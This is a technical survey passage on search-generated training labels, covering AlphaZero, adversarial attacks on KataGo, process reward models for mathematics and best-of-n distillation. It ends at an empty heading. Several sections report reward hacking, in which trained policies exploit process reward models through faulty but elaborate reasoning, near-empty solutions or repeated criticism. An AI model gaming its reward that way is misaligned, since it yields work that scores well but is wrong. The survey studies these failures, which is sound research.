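After 40 days of training and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75% of games, so the network trained on search results was still far weaker alone than with search. But even without search, it was almost as strong as the program that beat the European champion in 2015, which used search and had a rating of 3,144.

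Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human experts' moves. It was better at predicting what professionals would play, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported similar success in chess and shogi. AlphaZero lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. It lost eight of 100 against the champion shogi program Elmo. Later programs are stronger, but these results established that search-generated labels could take a network from random to superhuman play.

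### Where the new information comes from

AlphaGo Zero had what its developers call "perfect knowledge of the game rules". The search used the rules to work out the exact position after each move, and the program used them to score finished games, so neither step depended on anything the network had learned.

This gives the program a way to correct its own mistakes. If the network overrates some kind of position, the search steers towards it. The program then plays the position out, and if it loses, the label is −1 whatever the network estimated. The self-made labels in West-of-N had no such check.

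*AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites game-playing programs as evidence that reward-driven training can produce new knowledge, not only recombine training data. Its best-known example is a move by the original AlphaGo in 2016 that went against centuries of Go theory. AlphaGo Zero came to prefer corner sequences that professionals had not known.

The result of a game reflects only the moves that both sides played. If neither side knows how to exploit a mistake, the player who made it may still win, and the mistake will get a favourable label.

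### Attacks on KataGo

KataGo, the strongest public Go program in 2022, was trained much as AlphaZero was. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs purely to beat KataGo. Each attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network in its own search to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could query that network but not see its weights.

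The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this trick, a second attacker found a more serious weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This second attacker lost to human amateurs, but one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer assistance.

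More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won most games. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 97% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions (or "visits") per move, which is enough for superhuman play. It won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, though these two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

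KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions containing such rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked the resulting networks and tested two other defences. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a different type, a vision transformer, trained from scratch by self-play. The table shows how often new ring attacks won. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

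| Defended program | Attacker's wins, less search | Attacker's wins, more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | – | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | – | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% at 65,536 visits |

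Each defence worked well against attacks the program had already encountered. In the nine-round experiment, the defender learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, but attackers could defeat it again by slightly changing the shape or contents of the ring. People see little difference between these variants and can easily defend against all of them. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the defender's computing power. However, its failure at 4,096 visits suggests the defence had made attacks harder.

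The transformer result makes it unlikely that the convolutional network causes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program whose opponents all share its blind spots will rarely explore them. This is a problem of coverage, since the rules would have scored these games correctly but the games hardly ever occurred in training.

### Optimal play in Connect Four and Chomp

Nobody can calculate perfect play in Go, so it is hard to say how many of a program's labels are wrong. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) studied Connect Four and Chomp, which both have exact solvers. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses.

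The researchers trained their own AlphaZero-style programs and recorded 60 games of self-play for each setting. They also trained versions with an extra loss term that rewarded the network for matching the solver's best moves.

| | Connect Four | Chomp, 9 × 10 | Chomp, 10 × 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal moves, standard training | 78.5% | 60.9% | 47.4% |
| Games without a mistake, standard training | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
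| Optimal moves, with solver labels | 84.9% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Games without a mistake, with solver labels | 0 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

With standard training, the first move was wrong in every Chomp game. In 14% of the Connect Four positions that were lost for the player to move, that player still won because the opponent missed the winning line, so self-play would falsely label those positions as wins.

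Such labels cannot be the whole explanation, because they became slightly more common in Connect Four (17%) when the solver's labels improved play. The experiments were small, with three training runs per setting, and the researchers did not vary the amount of search. A larger program might do much better. But coverage still mattered when the labels were exact. The Chomp program that never made a mistake on the 10 × 11 board chose an optimal move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random play.

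### When deeper search chooses worse moves

More search reduced the damage from a faulty evaluation in KataGo's case, but it can also increase such damage. In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl studied artificial games in which looking further ahead led to worse decisions, an effect known as game-tree pathology or lookahead pathology.

In a simple model of how this happens, every position has two moves, there are no draws, and the values of neighbouring positions are independent. The search looks ahead to a fixed depth, where an evaluation labels a win as a loss, or a loss as a win, with a small probability e. It then works backwards, assuming each player picks the best move.

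- In a lost position, both moves lose. The search wrongly sees a win if it overrates either of them, so the chance of a mistake is about 2e.
- In a won position with one winning move, the search wrongly sees a loss if it underrates that move. The chance is about e.
- In a won position with two winning moves, it would have to underrate both, which almost never happens.

If the share of lost positions is the same at every depth, it must be 38%, and 76% of won positions then have only one winning move. Going back two levels therefore multiplies the chance of a mistake by about 1.53 in both won and lost positions. If the error rate at the bottom is 1%, a ten-move search misjudges more than 7% of positions. The cause resembles that of over-optimisation under best-of-n.

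This effect is mostly absent from real games because neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. A won position then often has several winning moves, so the search can underrate one of them without harm. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises earlier findings that the effect is strongest when there are many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions differ greatly in value, and the evaluation can take only a few distinct values. The earlier work also found the effect in parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

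Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that Monte Carlo tree search, the family that includes AlphaZero's search, can have the same problem. They built artificial games in which they could set the probability that a move other than the best one throws away a win. When this probability was 100%, more search led to worse choices under every setting they tried. At 50%, the effect almost disappeared. They also proved that with enough exploration it can occur even if the evaluation is perfect. The search averages the values of all the positions it visits. Deep in these games, the proportion of wins is nearly the same whatever the first move was, so the average no longer shows which first move was better.

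AlphaZero's search is less exposed to pathology, in which more search leads to worse play, because the network's probabilities concentrate the visits on a few promising moves. In chess and shogi, its playing strength rose with thinking time. KataGo's results do not show pathology either, since it lost less often as it searched more. However, Nguyen and Ramanujan found that in 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed the outcome, so the conditions that risk pathology occur in real games. They recommend measuring how performance changes with the amount of search before relying on search.

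### The perfect-simulator argument

One objection to drawing lessons from these programs is that language models have nothing like the rules of Go. A system that trains on its own outputs can improve by getting new information, or by using computation to bring out what it has already learned implicitly. AlphaZero gets new information through computation alone, because its simulator is exact and the rules fully define Go. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, searches with a learned model of the game, but it also plays real games, which expose the model's mistakes.

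A search scored by an LLM judge has no such source. The judge's knowledge limits what a policy can learn from the labels, and a policy trained hard on them is likely to over-optimise. On this view, the gains from self-training run out after a few rounds, because a model that has learned to produce only outputs it rates highly can no longer distinguish the better ones from the worse.

Even so, computation alone can improve a model a great deal. Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, so a model can generate many answers, pick out the good ones and learn to produce them directly. The Hex network gained in a similar way when it learned to match a 10,000-simulation search without looking ahead. Such gains have a limit, though it need not be low, and they require a judge that remains reliable on the answers the search selects.

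Games and language also differ less than the objection suggests. Most of AlphaZero's simulations end in a learned estimate rather than an actual game result, and KataGo had a blind spot despite its exact simulator. The programs improved because actual game results kept correcting the learned estimates in the positions that search reached. Experts who regularly relabel a policy's latest outputs correct an LLM judge in the same way, though more slowly and less reliably. In mathematics and programming, a checker can often determine whether a finished answer is correct, so tree search over solution steps is the closest counterpart to these games.

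## Step-by-step labels for mathematical reasoning

Comparing a solution's final answer with the known one doesn't show which step went wrong, or whether a right answer came from sound reasoning. A process reward model scores every step. Developers use the scores to choose among finished solutions, guide a search through unfinished ones, or reward a model during training. The labels for training process reward models have come from people, independently sampled continuations and tree search. People can judge whether a step is valid, while the two automatic methods test whether a particular model can get from that step to the right answer.

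### Labels from people

OpenAI collected the best-known set of human labels, PRM800K, for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Labellers read GPT-4's solutions to competition problems and marked each step positive, negative or neutral, where positive meant correct and reasonable. The dataset has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

As with the robot planner's clips, search chose the outputs and an outside judge labelled them. Labels on solutions with obvious mistakes are less valuable, so the researchers favoured convincing solutions with wrong answers, meaning those that their current process reward model scored highly. They also retrained that model several times while collecting labels. Labelling cost too much for OpenAI to test at full scale how much this selection helped.

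### Labels from sampled continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a procedure that needs only problems with known answers:

1. Sample solutions to each problem and split them into steps.
2. From the end of each step, let a model called the completer write N independent continuations.
3. Compare each continuation's final answer with the known one.
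4. Give the step a hard label, which is "good" if any continuation was right, or a soft label, which is the share that were right.

Math-Shepherd labelled each solution step using eight continuations generated by a 7-billion-parameter model. This produced about 170,000 labelled solutions to grade-school problems (GSM8K) and 270,000 to competition problems (MATH).

Let p be the chance that the completer reaches the right answer from a given step. The soft label estimates p, and the hard label is "good" with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Neither label measures whether the step is valid. On a hard problem, p can be low after a valid step because the completer can't solve the rest. After a faulty step, p can be above zero because the completer sometimes ignores the mistake or makes another that cancels it.

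Suppose the completer reaches the correct answer 30% of the time after a certain valid step and 10% of the time after a certain faulty step. The table shows how often the hard label is wrong.

| Continuations | Valid step marked bad | Faulty step marked good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 10% |
| 4 | 24% | 34% |
| 8 | 6% | 57% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 81% |
| 64 | almost never | 99.9% |

As the number of continuations grows, the hard label converges on whether p is above zero, which is true of both steps, rather than on whether the step is valid. If half of all steps were like the valid one and half like the faulty one, label accuracy would peak at 71% with five continuations and fall to 59% with 16. Wang, Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they checked 160 steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at N = 4 and became less accurate as N grew, which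 they attributed to faulty steps being marked good. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels. But a soft label also mixes the quality of a step with the difficulty of the problem, and it is imprecise with eight continuations, with a standard deviation of 0.16 for the valid step above.

A step's label depends as much on the completer as on the step itself. Larger completers gave better labels, as did completers that had already trained on the questions. Two developers using different completers can therefore correctly compute opposite labels for the same step.

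In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team tried every threshold up to seven successes. The reward models got worse as the threshold rose, so "good if any succeeds" was the best rule available. A likely reason is that stricter rules wrongly mark more valid steps bad, and these errors accumulate over a solution. Requiring two successes out of eight would mark the faulty step good only 19% of the time, but it would mark the valid step bad 26% of the time. If a sound solution contains five steps like the valid one, the chance that at least one is marked bad is 26% under the lenient rule and 77% under the stricter one. The researchers also discarded everything after the first step marked bad, so each time this happened to a sound solution, they lost the rest of it.

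### Binary search and reused continuations

Sampling eight continuations from every step takes a lot of compute, and most of the samples come from steps that are obviously right or wrong. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues at Google, 2024) describes OmegaPRM, which uses a tree search to choose which steps to sample from.

The program starts with a solution that has a wrong answer and samples eight continuations from the midpoint. If any reaches the correct answer, the program treats the first half as sound and searches the second half for the mistake. If none does, it searches the first half. It repeats this until one step remains. A 16-step solution needs four such checks, or 32 continuations, compared with 128 for checking every step.

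The program also stores the continuations in a tree, and later searches start from the stored ones. It chooses a wrong continuation with the highest value of

0.5^(1 − c) · 0.9^(length/500) + a bonus for rarely visited starting points,

where c is the share of successes from the point where the continuation began and length is in tokens. Ignoring the bonus, a wrong 500-token continuation scores 0.83 if seven of the eight from that point succeeded, and 0.49 if only one did. The search therefore favours mistakes that the model usually avoids. It skips starting points from which every continuation succeeded or every one failed.

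With the same computing budget, checking every step produced 200,000 labels, while OmegaPRM produced 15 million. The researchers used 1.5 million of these, which is still more than a hundred per problem. Many of them share their opening steps, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated labels.

In OmegaPRM, search affects which steps get labels, but each label's value still comes from sampling ordinary continuations and checking them against a known answer. Because no learned model scores the steps, OmegaPRM cannot copy a reward model's errors into its labels, as the self-labelled pairs in West-of-N could. For the same reason, it does not look for steps that a reward model overrates. It finds mistakes the policy already makes, which may differ from those a policy makes after training has rewarded it for high scores.

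Binary search is also more sensitive to lucky rescues than checking every step. Suppose a 16-step solution goes wrong at step 5, with a success rate of 30% before the mistake and 10% after it. Binary search finds the right step only if the checks at steps 8, 6 and 5 all fail and the check at step 4 succeeds, which happens 8% of the time. Checking every step and taking the first one marked bad would be right 34% of the time. If the success rate after the mistake is 1% instead, the two methods are about equally accurate, at 74% for binary search and 73% for checking every step. Luo and colleagues assumed there were no such errors when they derived the method. To reduce them, they removed problems that were too easy or too hard for the model.

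### Labels from a search guided by the reward model

The search in *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) is closer to AlphaZero's, because a learned value model guides it and later trains on the results. After a search, a step counts as good if some path through it in the tree reaches the right answer. The label itself measures progress. It starts at 0, and each step changes it by

±(1 − current value)/(m + 1),

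with a plus sign for a good step and a minus sign for a bad one, and never below 0. Here m is the smallest number of steps still needed to reach the right answer. For a bad step it keeps the value from before that step. A sound four-step solution passes through 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If its third step were bad, the value would drop from 0.5 to 0.33.

Here the learned scorer can affect the labels because it determines how many continuations each step gets. If it underrates the valid step from the earlier example and the search finishes only two continuations from there, there is a 49% chance that neither succeeds and the step is labelled faulty. If it overrates the faulty step and the search finishes 50 continuations, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one succeeds and the step is labelled valid. In both cases the wrong label matches the scorer's mistake. OmegaPRM largely avoids this problem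 by sampling a fixed number of continuations at each check.

A search guided by a learned scorer will reach the steps that the scorer overrates. If such a step never leads to the right answer, more searching will not give it a good label, and the next value model learns from the corrected label. The results of finished games correct AlphaZero's value estimates in the same way. Whether guided search improves the labels therefore depends on how often the model reaches the right answer despite a faulty step, which can happen fairly often on mathematics problems with short numerical answers.

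### Tests of the labels

Luo and colleagues compared process reward models trained on different labels by using them in a weighted vote. Each of 64 sampled solutions counts as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the score the reward model gives that solution. The table gives the percentage of 500 competition problems that each method solved.

| Labels | Gemini Pro | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
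| None (plain majority vote) | 67.2 | 54.7 |
| Math-Shepherd's published labels | 67.2 | 57.4 |
| Continuations from every step, sampled by Luo and colleagues | 67.2 | 55.2 |
| PRM800K | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| OmegaPRM | 69.4 | 58.2 |

OmegaPRM's labels gave the best results with both models, but the lead over the next best was only four to nine problems. The comparison favours tree search for a given amount of computing, though it does not isolate the effect of choosing which steps to label, because OmegaPRM also produces far more labels for the same computation. ReST-MCTS had an even smaller lead over Math-Shepherd on competition problems, scoring 39.0% to Math-Shepherd's 38.3% in a weighted vote among 256 solutions.

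Weighted voting is also a less demanding test of the reward model than best-of-n. A badly overrated solution that best-of-n would select adds only one large vote, which many ordinary solutions can outvote.

The Qwen team's comparison is larger and more revealing, though it includes no labels from tree search. The team trained reward models with 7 billion parameters on each kind of label and measured their best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over seven benchmarks. It also tested them on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first faulty step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and sound solutions.

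| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench, average | ProcessBench, hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 7.7 |
| Continuations (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 19.8 |
| LLM judge (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 36.1 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 44.3 |

The model trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors, even though those labels had the fewest samples and covered only one of the benchmarks' sources of problems. In best-of-8 selection, the differences between models were small, their order nearly reversed, and none beat a simple majority vote (66.2).

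The errors on the hardest problems fit the arithmetic above. The model trained on Qwen's continuations accepted only 54% of fully sound solutions, compared with 95% for the model trained on the judge's labels. On hard problems, many valid steps have low success rates, so a reward model trained on labels from continuations learns to score them low.

Zhang and colleagues at Qwen attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which become more common as problems get harder. Best-of-8 accuracy credits a reward model for picking these solutions. On such solutions alone, the model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 3.8% of cases, and the one trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. Several public process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so they were largely scoring the answer. Under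 best-of-8, models trained on continuations worked better when the researchers used only the last step's score, while the other models worked better with the product or minimum of all the step scores. This makes sense if a continuation-trained model's score is a forecast, because a forecast made at the last step takes every earlier step into account.

Combining labels from continuations and an LLM judge helped. The team kept only the solutions where both methods gave the same location for the first error, about 40% of the data. A model trained on these matched one trained on all the judge's labels. The team's final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger dataset filtered in the same way, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 under best-of-8.

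Whether to use hard or soft labels remains unsettled. Hard labels did clearly better in the Qwen experiments after filtering, soft labels were more accurate for OmegaPRM (70.1% against 63.3% of steps classified correctly), and the choice made no real difference in Math-Shepherd. Filtering may account for some of the disagreement, since it removes many of the wrong steps that hard labels mark as correct because a later completion happened to reach the right answer.

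A proof checker can label steps without relying on a completer. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and marks the first step that fails the check. This is meant to test validity directly, but translation mistakes can produce wrong labels. In one example, a sound step used the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m. The Lean translation cited the library's lemma in a form the installed version didn't accept, so the step was labelled incorrect.

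### Beam search against step scores

Process reward models allow a stronger search than best-of-n, because a program can drop poor solutions early. In beam search, the program samples N versions of the first step, keeps the best-scoring 1/M of them, samples M next steps from each one it kept, and repeats. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared beam search with best-of-n on competition problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and budgets of up to 256 solutions.

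They first trained a reward model on PRM800K, but even best-of-n exploited it easily. They attributed this to differences between the labelled solutions, which GPT-4 had written, and PaLM 2's. They switched to labels derived from PaLM 2's own continuations, which were probably less accurate about whether a step was valid but covered the kind of solutions PaLM 2 writes. The Math-Shepherd researchers gave the same explanation for why their labels beat PRM800K, and also noted that their dataset was four times as large. Accurate labels on another model's solutions can therefore be less useful than less accurate labels on the policy's own.

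With the new reward model, beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. On the easier problems, larger budgets made beam search less accurate but did not do the same to best-of-n. On moderately hard problems beam search stayed ahead, and on the hardest neither method made much progress. Some of beam search's solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long.

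For a given budget, beam search optimises harder than best-of-n sampling because it selects again at every step. Keeping the best quarter of the candidates can move the output distribution by up to log 4, or 1.4 nats, so ten rounds can move it by almost 14 nats. Best-of-256 moves it by at most 4.5 nats. On easy problems the policy is usually right already, so the extra selection can improve little and mostly amplifies the scorer's errors. On harder problems, right answers are rare enough that the scorer's guidance is worth the risk of amplifying its errors.

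Snell and colleagues also tried letting the model write up to three more steps before scoring each candidate. Looking ahead should make the scores more accurate, but it did worse than the other methods given the same amount of computation. They attributed this to the computation used by the extra steps, and also suggested that the strongest search had exploited the scorer most.

These results are for 2024 models. Step scores have since improved, but searching by step has still had only a small advantage in some tests. When the Qwen team used its 72-billion-parameter process reward model to choose the best of eight candidates at every step, average accuracy was 66.6%, against 66.5% when an ordinary reward model of the same size chose among eight complete solutions. The team suggested that a search needs a forecast of whether a step will lead to success, rather than a score for whether the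 step is valid. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) makes the related point that taking the highest-scoring step each time would be optimal if the scores correctly ranked possible next steps by their chance of success. On this view, labels from continuations are flawed as judgements of a step's validity but suited to guiding a search, at least until the search produces steps unlike those in the training data.

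Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, propose a formula for when to stop widening the search. They assume that one of n candidates is right, that its quality exceeds the others' by Δ, and that scores have normal noise with standard deviation σ. The best score among the wrong candidates is then inflated by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). This exceeds Δ once n is greater than

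1 + e^(Δ²/(2σ²)),

which is about 8 candidates for Δ = 2σ and 91 for Δ = 3σ.

Passing this limit does not by itself make search harmful, because the limit comes from a model in which every added candidate is wrong. If the share of correct candidates instead stays the same as n grows, accuracy keeps rising, as true quality did in the earlier noise-only example.

The experiment covered 5,975 questions in ten subjects and three policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With Math-Shepherd's reward model, widening the beam from one to four raised accuracy by between 3.4 and 8.9 percentage points. When the policy's own confidence served as the score, the same change left accuracy flat for one policy and lowered it by 5.4 and 3.9 points for the other two. Four was the widest beam that resources allowed, so the experiment shows that step rewards still help under moderate search but doesn't show how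 wide the beam can get before they fail.

### Training against step scores

Math-Shepherd gave early evidence that a reward model can become less useful after a policy is trained on its scores. Reinforcement learning with the model's step scores raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on competition problems from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when training used scores for whole solutions. Before training, using the reward model to choose the best of 256 solutions gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After training, it gave 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for the vote. The researchers thought the reward model was now too weak for the improved policy. Over-optimisation would produce the same result, since the policy had learned to write solutions that this model scored highly. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, accuracy fell as the number of candidate solutions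 rose, while with 70-billion-parameter reward models it kept rising.

Several of the researchers behind Math-Shepherd worked at DeepSeek, but about a year later the company trained its best-known reasoning model without step rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says the company avoided all learned reward models for reasoning, whether they scored steps or whole answers. It had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and retraining them would have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process. Instead, it used rules that checked the final answer or ran the program against tests, plus a reward for the right format. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek used learned rewards for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because with longer training the model risked learning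 to exploit them.

DeepSeek also tried tree search in the style of AlphaZero and gave it up. A language model has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves. When DeepSeek limited how many the search tried from each point, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended at every step on a value model, and a good one was hard to train, so repeated rounds of search and retraining did not keep improving the policy. These were one company's engineering judgements, not a controlled comparison, and they do not show that better labels would have failed.

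In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. Its reward rose above 0.9 out of 1, but it solved fewer than 4% of the problems. They attributed 43% of the rise in reward to style.

The two kinds of reward model failed differently. Skywork's model estimates the chance of success, and the policy trained with it learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning. Qwen's model looks for the first error, and the policy trained with it learned to write very little, which left almost nothing to get wrong. In a separate test, Qwen's model often still gave a solution a high score after the researchers paired it with an unrelated question. Every step in such a solution may be valid even though the solution is useless for the question asked. Validity labels therefore have their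 own weakness, because a policy can satisfy them without making progress.

The experiment was a harsh test because AIME problems are far too hard for a policy of this size. The policy had few correct solutions to reinforce, and it was easier to raise the score by other means. Accuracy stagnated at a low level, whereas Math-Shepherd's policy had improved on problems within its reach. Still, the result shows that a high step score can be a poor guide to accuracy after training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar pattern in critique writing. Late in training, the reward for the critique kept rising while the reward for the final verdict fell, because the model had learned to repeat the same criticism.

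### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have optimised equally hard against two process reward models, one trained on sampled labels and one on labels from tree search. The comparisons for OmegaPRM and ReST-MCTS come closest, but both used weighted voting. As Luo and colleagues added solutions to the vote, OmegaPRM kept its lead while the other reward models' results converged on those of a plain majority vote. These results do not show how the reward models would compare when a single overrated solution can win.

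*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that the usual evaluations measure how well a model finds errors or ranks existing solutions, not how it behaves when a search or a policy optimises solutions against its score. High benchmark accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model will resist exploitation. Qwen's model scores 73.5 on ProcessBench and Skywork's larger one scores 42.1, but Tiwari and colleagues found that policies exploited both kinds.

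A fair test would use the same policy, completer and problems, and train one reward model on each kind of label. It should be run once with equal numbers of labels and once with equal computation, since OmegaPRM's main advantage is that its labels take less computation to produce. The researchers would then widen a beam search, or lengthen a training run, and compare the two reward models at equal gains in proxy reward. They would also need people or a proof checker to examine the steps, because counting right answers would credit solutions that succeed despite a wrong step, and the same error corrupts the labels.

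The result is hard to predict. OmegaPRM's labels concentrate on the points where a solution that started well goes wrong, which should help a reward model separate similar candidates, as the robot planner needed. But many of the solutions that beam search and reinforcement learning used to exploit reward models were empty, repetitive or very short. Continuations from an ordinary policy's near misses would seldom include such solutions, however the tree search chose among them.

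## Training a language model on selected outputs

A developer who has found a good solution by search can train a language model to write it, using the solution itself as the label. When the search is best-of-n, this is called best-of-n distillation. It saves compute because a model that has learned to imitate the selected answers generates only one answer per question, instead of the 64 that best-of-64 requires.

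A model that copied best-of-n exactly would over-optimise just as much. But developers can repeat the distillation, which takes the optimisation much further than the first search. Imitation also copies everything in a selected output, including parts the score does not measure.

### The distribution of winners

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, worked out which distribution a perfect imitator would have. For an output y, let p≤ be the probability that a single sample from the starting policy π₀ scores no higher than y, and p< the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same score, y wins among n samples with probability

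p≤ⁿ − p<ⁿ,

because every sample must score no higher than y, and at least one must be y itself. The paper writes the same probability as

π₀(y) · p≤^(n−1) · (1 + q + q² + … + q^(n−1)), where q = p</p≤.

Suppose a policy gives its lowest-scoring answer 50% of the time, its middle-scoring answer 30% of the time and its highest-scoring answer 20% of the time. Best-of-4 picks the lowest-scoring answer only if all four samples are that answer, which happens 0.5⁴ ≈ 6% of the time. It picks the middle-scoring answer 0.8⁴ − 0.5⁴ ≈ 35% of the time and the highest-scoring answer the remaining 59%.

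For long texts, duplicates are so rare that q is almost 1. The formula then reduces to the earlier n·u^(n−1) times the original probability, where u is the fraction of plain samples that score below the output. One round of distillation can therefore make an output at most n times as likely.

Best-of-n is also the exact solution to a KL-penalised problem. Apart from a correction for duplicates, the reward is log u, where u is the output's percentile written as a fraction, and the penalty strength is 1/(n − 1). Moving an output from the 1st percentile to the median raises this reward by 3.9, while moving it from the median to the top adds only 0.7. The reward therefore discourages bad outputs more than it encourages excellent ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this property and the reward's dependence on ranks alone make it more robust to over-optimisation than an ordinary reward.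 But an overrated output that ranks first still gets the highest possible reward.

### Forward and backward KL

A real network can't copy the distribution of selected outputs exactly, so the developer must choose how to measure the mismatch. KL divergence gives different results in its two directions. Forward KL averages over the selected outputs and is large when the trained model rarely produces outputs that are common among them. Backward KL averages over the trained model's own outputs and is large when many of them are rare among the selected outputs.

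Suppose half of the winners are answer A, half are answer B, and answer C never wins. A student that always writes A has a backward KL of 0.69 nats, but its forward KL is infinite because it never writes B. A student that writes A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20% has a forward KL of 0.22 nats, but its backward KL is infinite because it sometimes writes C.

The developer can reduce forward KL by sampling winners and training the student to make them more likely. This is ordinary imitation, and only here are the winners literally labels. Reducing backward KL is a form of reinforcement learning in which the developer samples from the student and rewards each output according to its percentile.

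BOND uses a weighted average of the forward and backward KL divergences, called the Jeffreys divergence. In a summarisation test, weighting the two equally reduced both. The resulting summaries ranked about as highly under the reward model as those from backward KL alone, and higher than those from forward KL alone.

The researchers estimated each output's percentile from 16 samples, which is too few to tell the 95th percentile from the 99th. The formula raises the percentile to the power n − 1, so this imprecision matters much more when n is large. The formula favours an output at the 99th percentile over one at the 95th by a factor of only 1.1 when n = 4, but by a factor of 13 when n = 64.

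### Repeated distillation

Sessa and colleagues avoid the need for a large n by repeatedly distilling best-of-n with a small n. Once the student has learned to imitate best-of-4, the developer runs best-of-4 on the student's outputs and distils again. If each distillation is exact, every sample in the second round is already equivalent to the best of four from the original model, so the best of four such samples is equivalent to the best of 16. A third round gives best-of-64.

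The KL divergence from the original policy rises from log 4 − 3/4 = 0.64 nats after one round to log 64 − 63/64 = 3.17 nats after three. Each later round adds more than the first, and the increase per round approaches log 4, or 1.39 nats.

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the proxy score has random noise and one in 1,000 outputs is badly overrated.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent search | KL (nats) | Share of bad outputs | Average true quality |
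|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0.1% | −0.01 |
| 1 | best-of-4 | 0.64 | 0.4% | 0.71 |
| 2 | best-of-16 | 1.84 | 1.6% | 1.15 |
| 3 | best-of-64 | 3.17 | 6.2% | 1.24 |
| 4 | best-of-256 | 4.55 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | best-of-1,024 | 5.93 | 64% | −2.38 |

A single round is fairly safe here because it can make the bad outputs at most four times as likely, but repeated rounds can exceed that limit. The fourth round undoes about two-thirds of the gain, and the fifth leaves the policy much worse than it was at the start, although the proxy score rises in every round. If the rounds continued indefinitely, the policy would produce only the outputs that the proxy scores highest.

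Repetition also reduces the sampling needed for heavy optimisation. Five rounds need 20 samples for each winner imitated (four per round), compared with 1,024 for a direct search. The computation required for a large n normally discourages developers from searching too hard, and iterative distillation removes that deterrent.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) draws the same contrast between a single round, which makes a policy only as good as best-of-n sampling from the starting policy, and repeated rounds, which continue to an equilibrium. Unlike in the relabelling rounds described earlier, the reward model never changes, so its errors stay the same while the equivalent n grows.

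### The results for BOND

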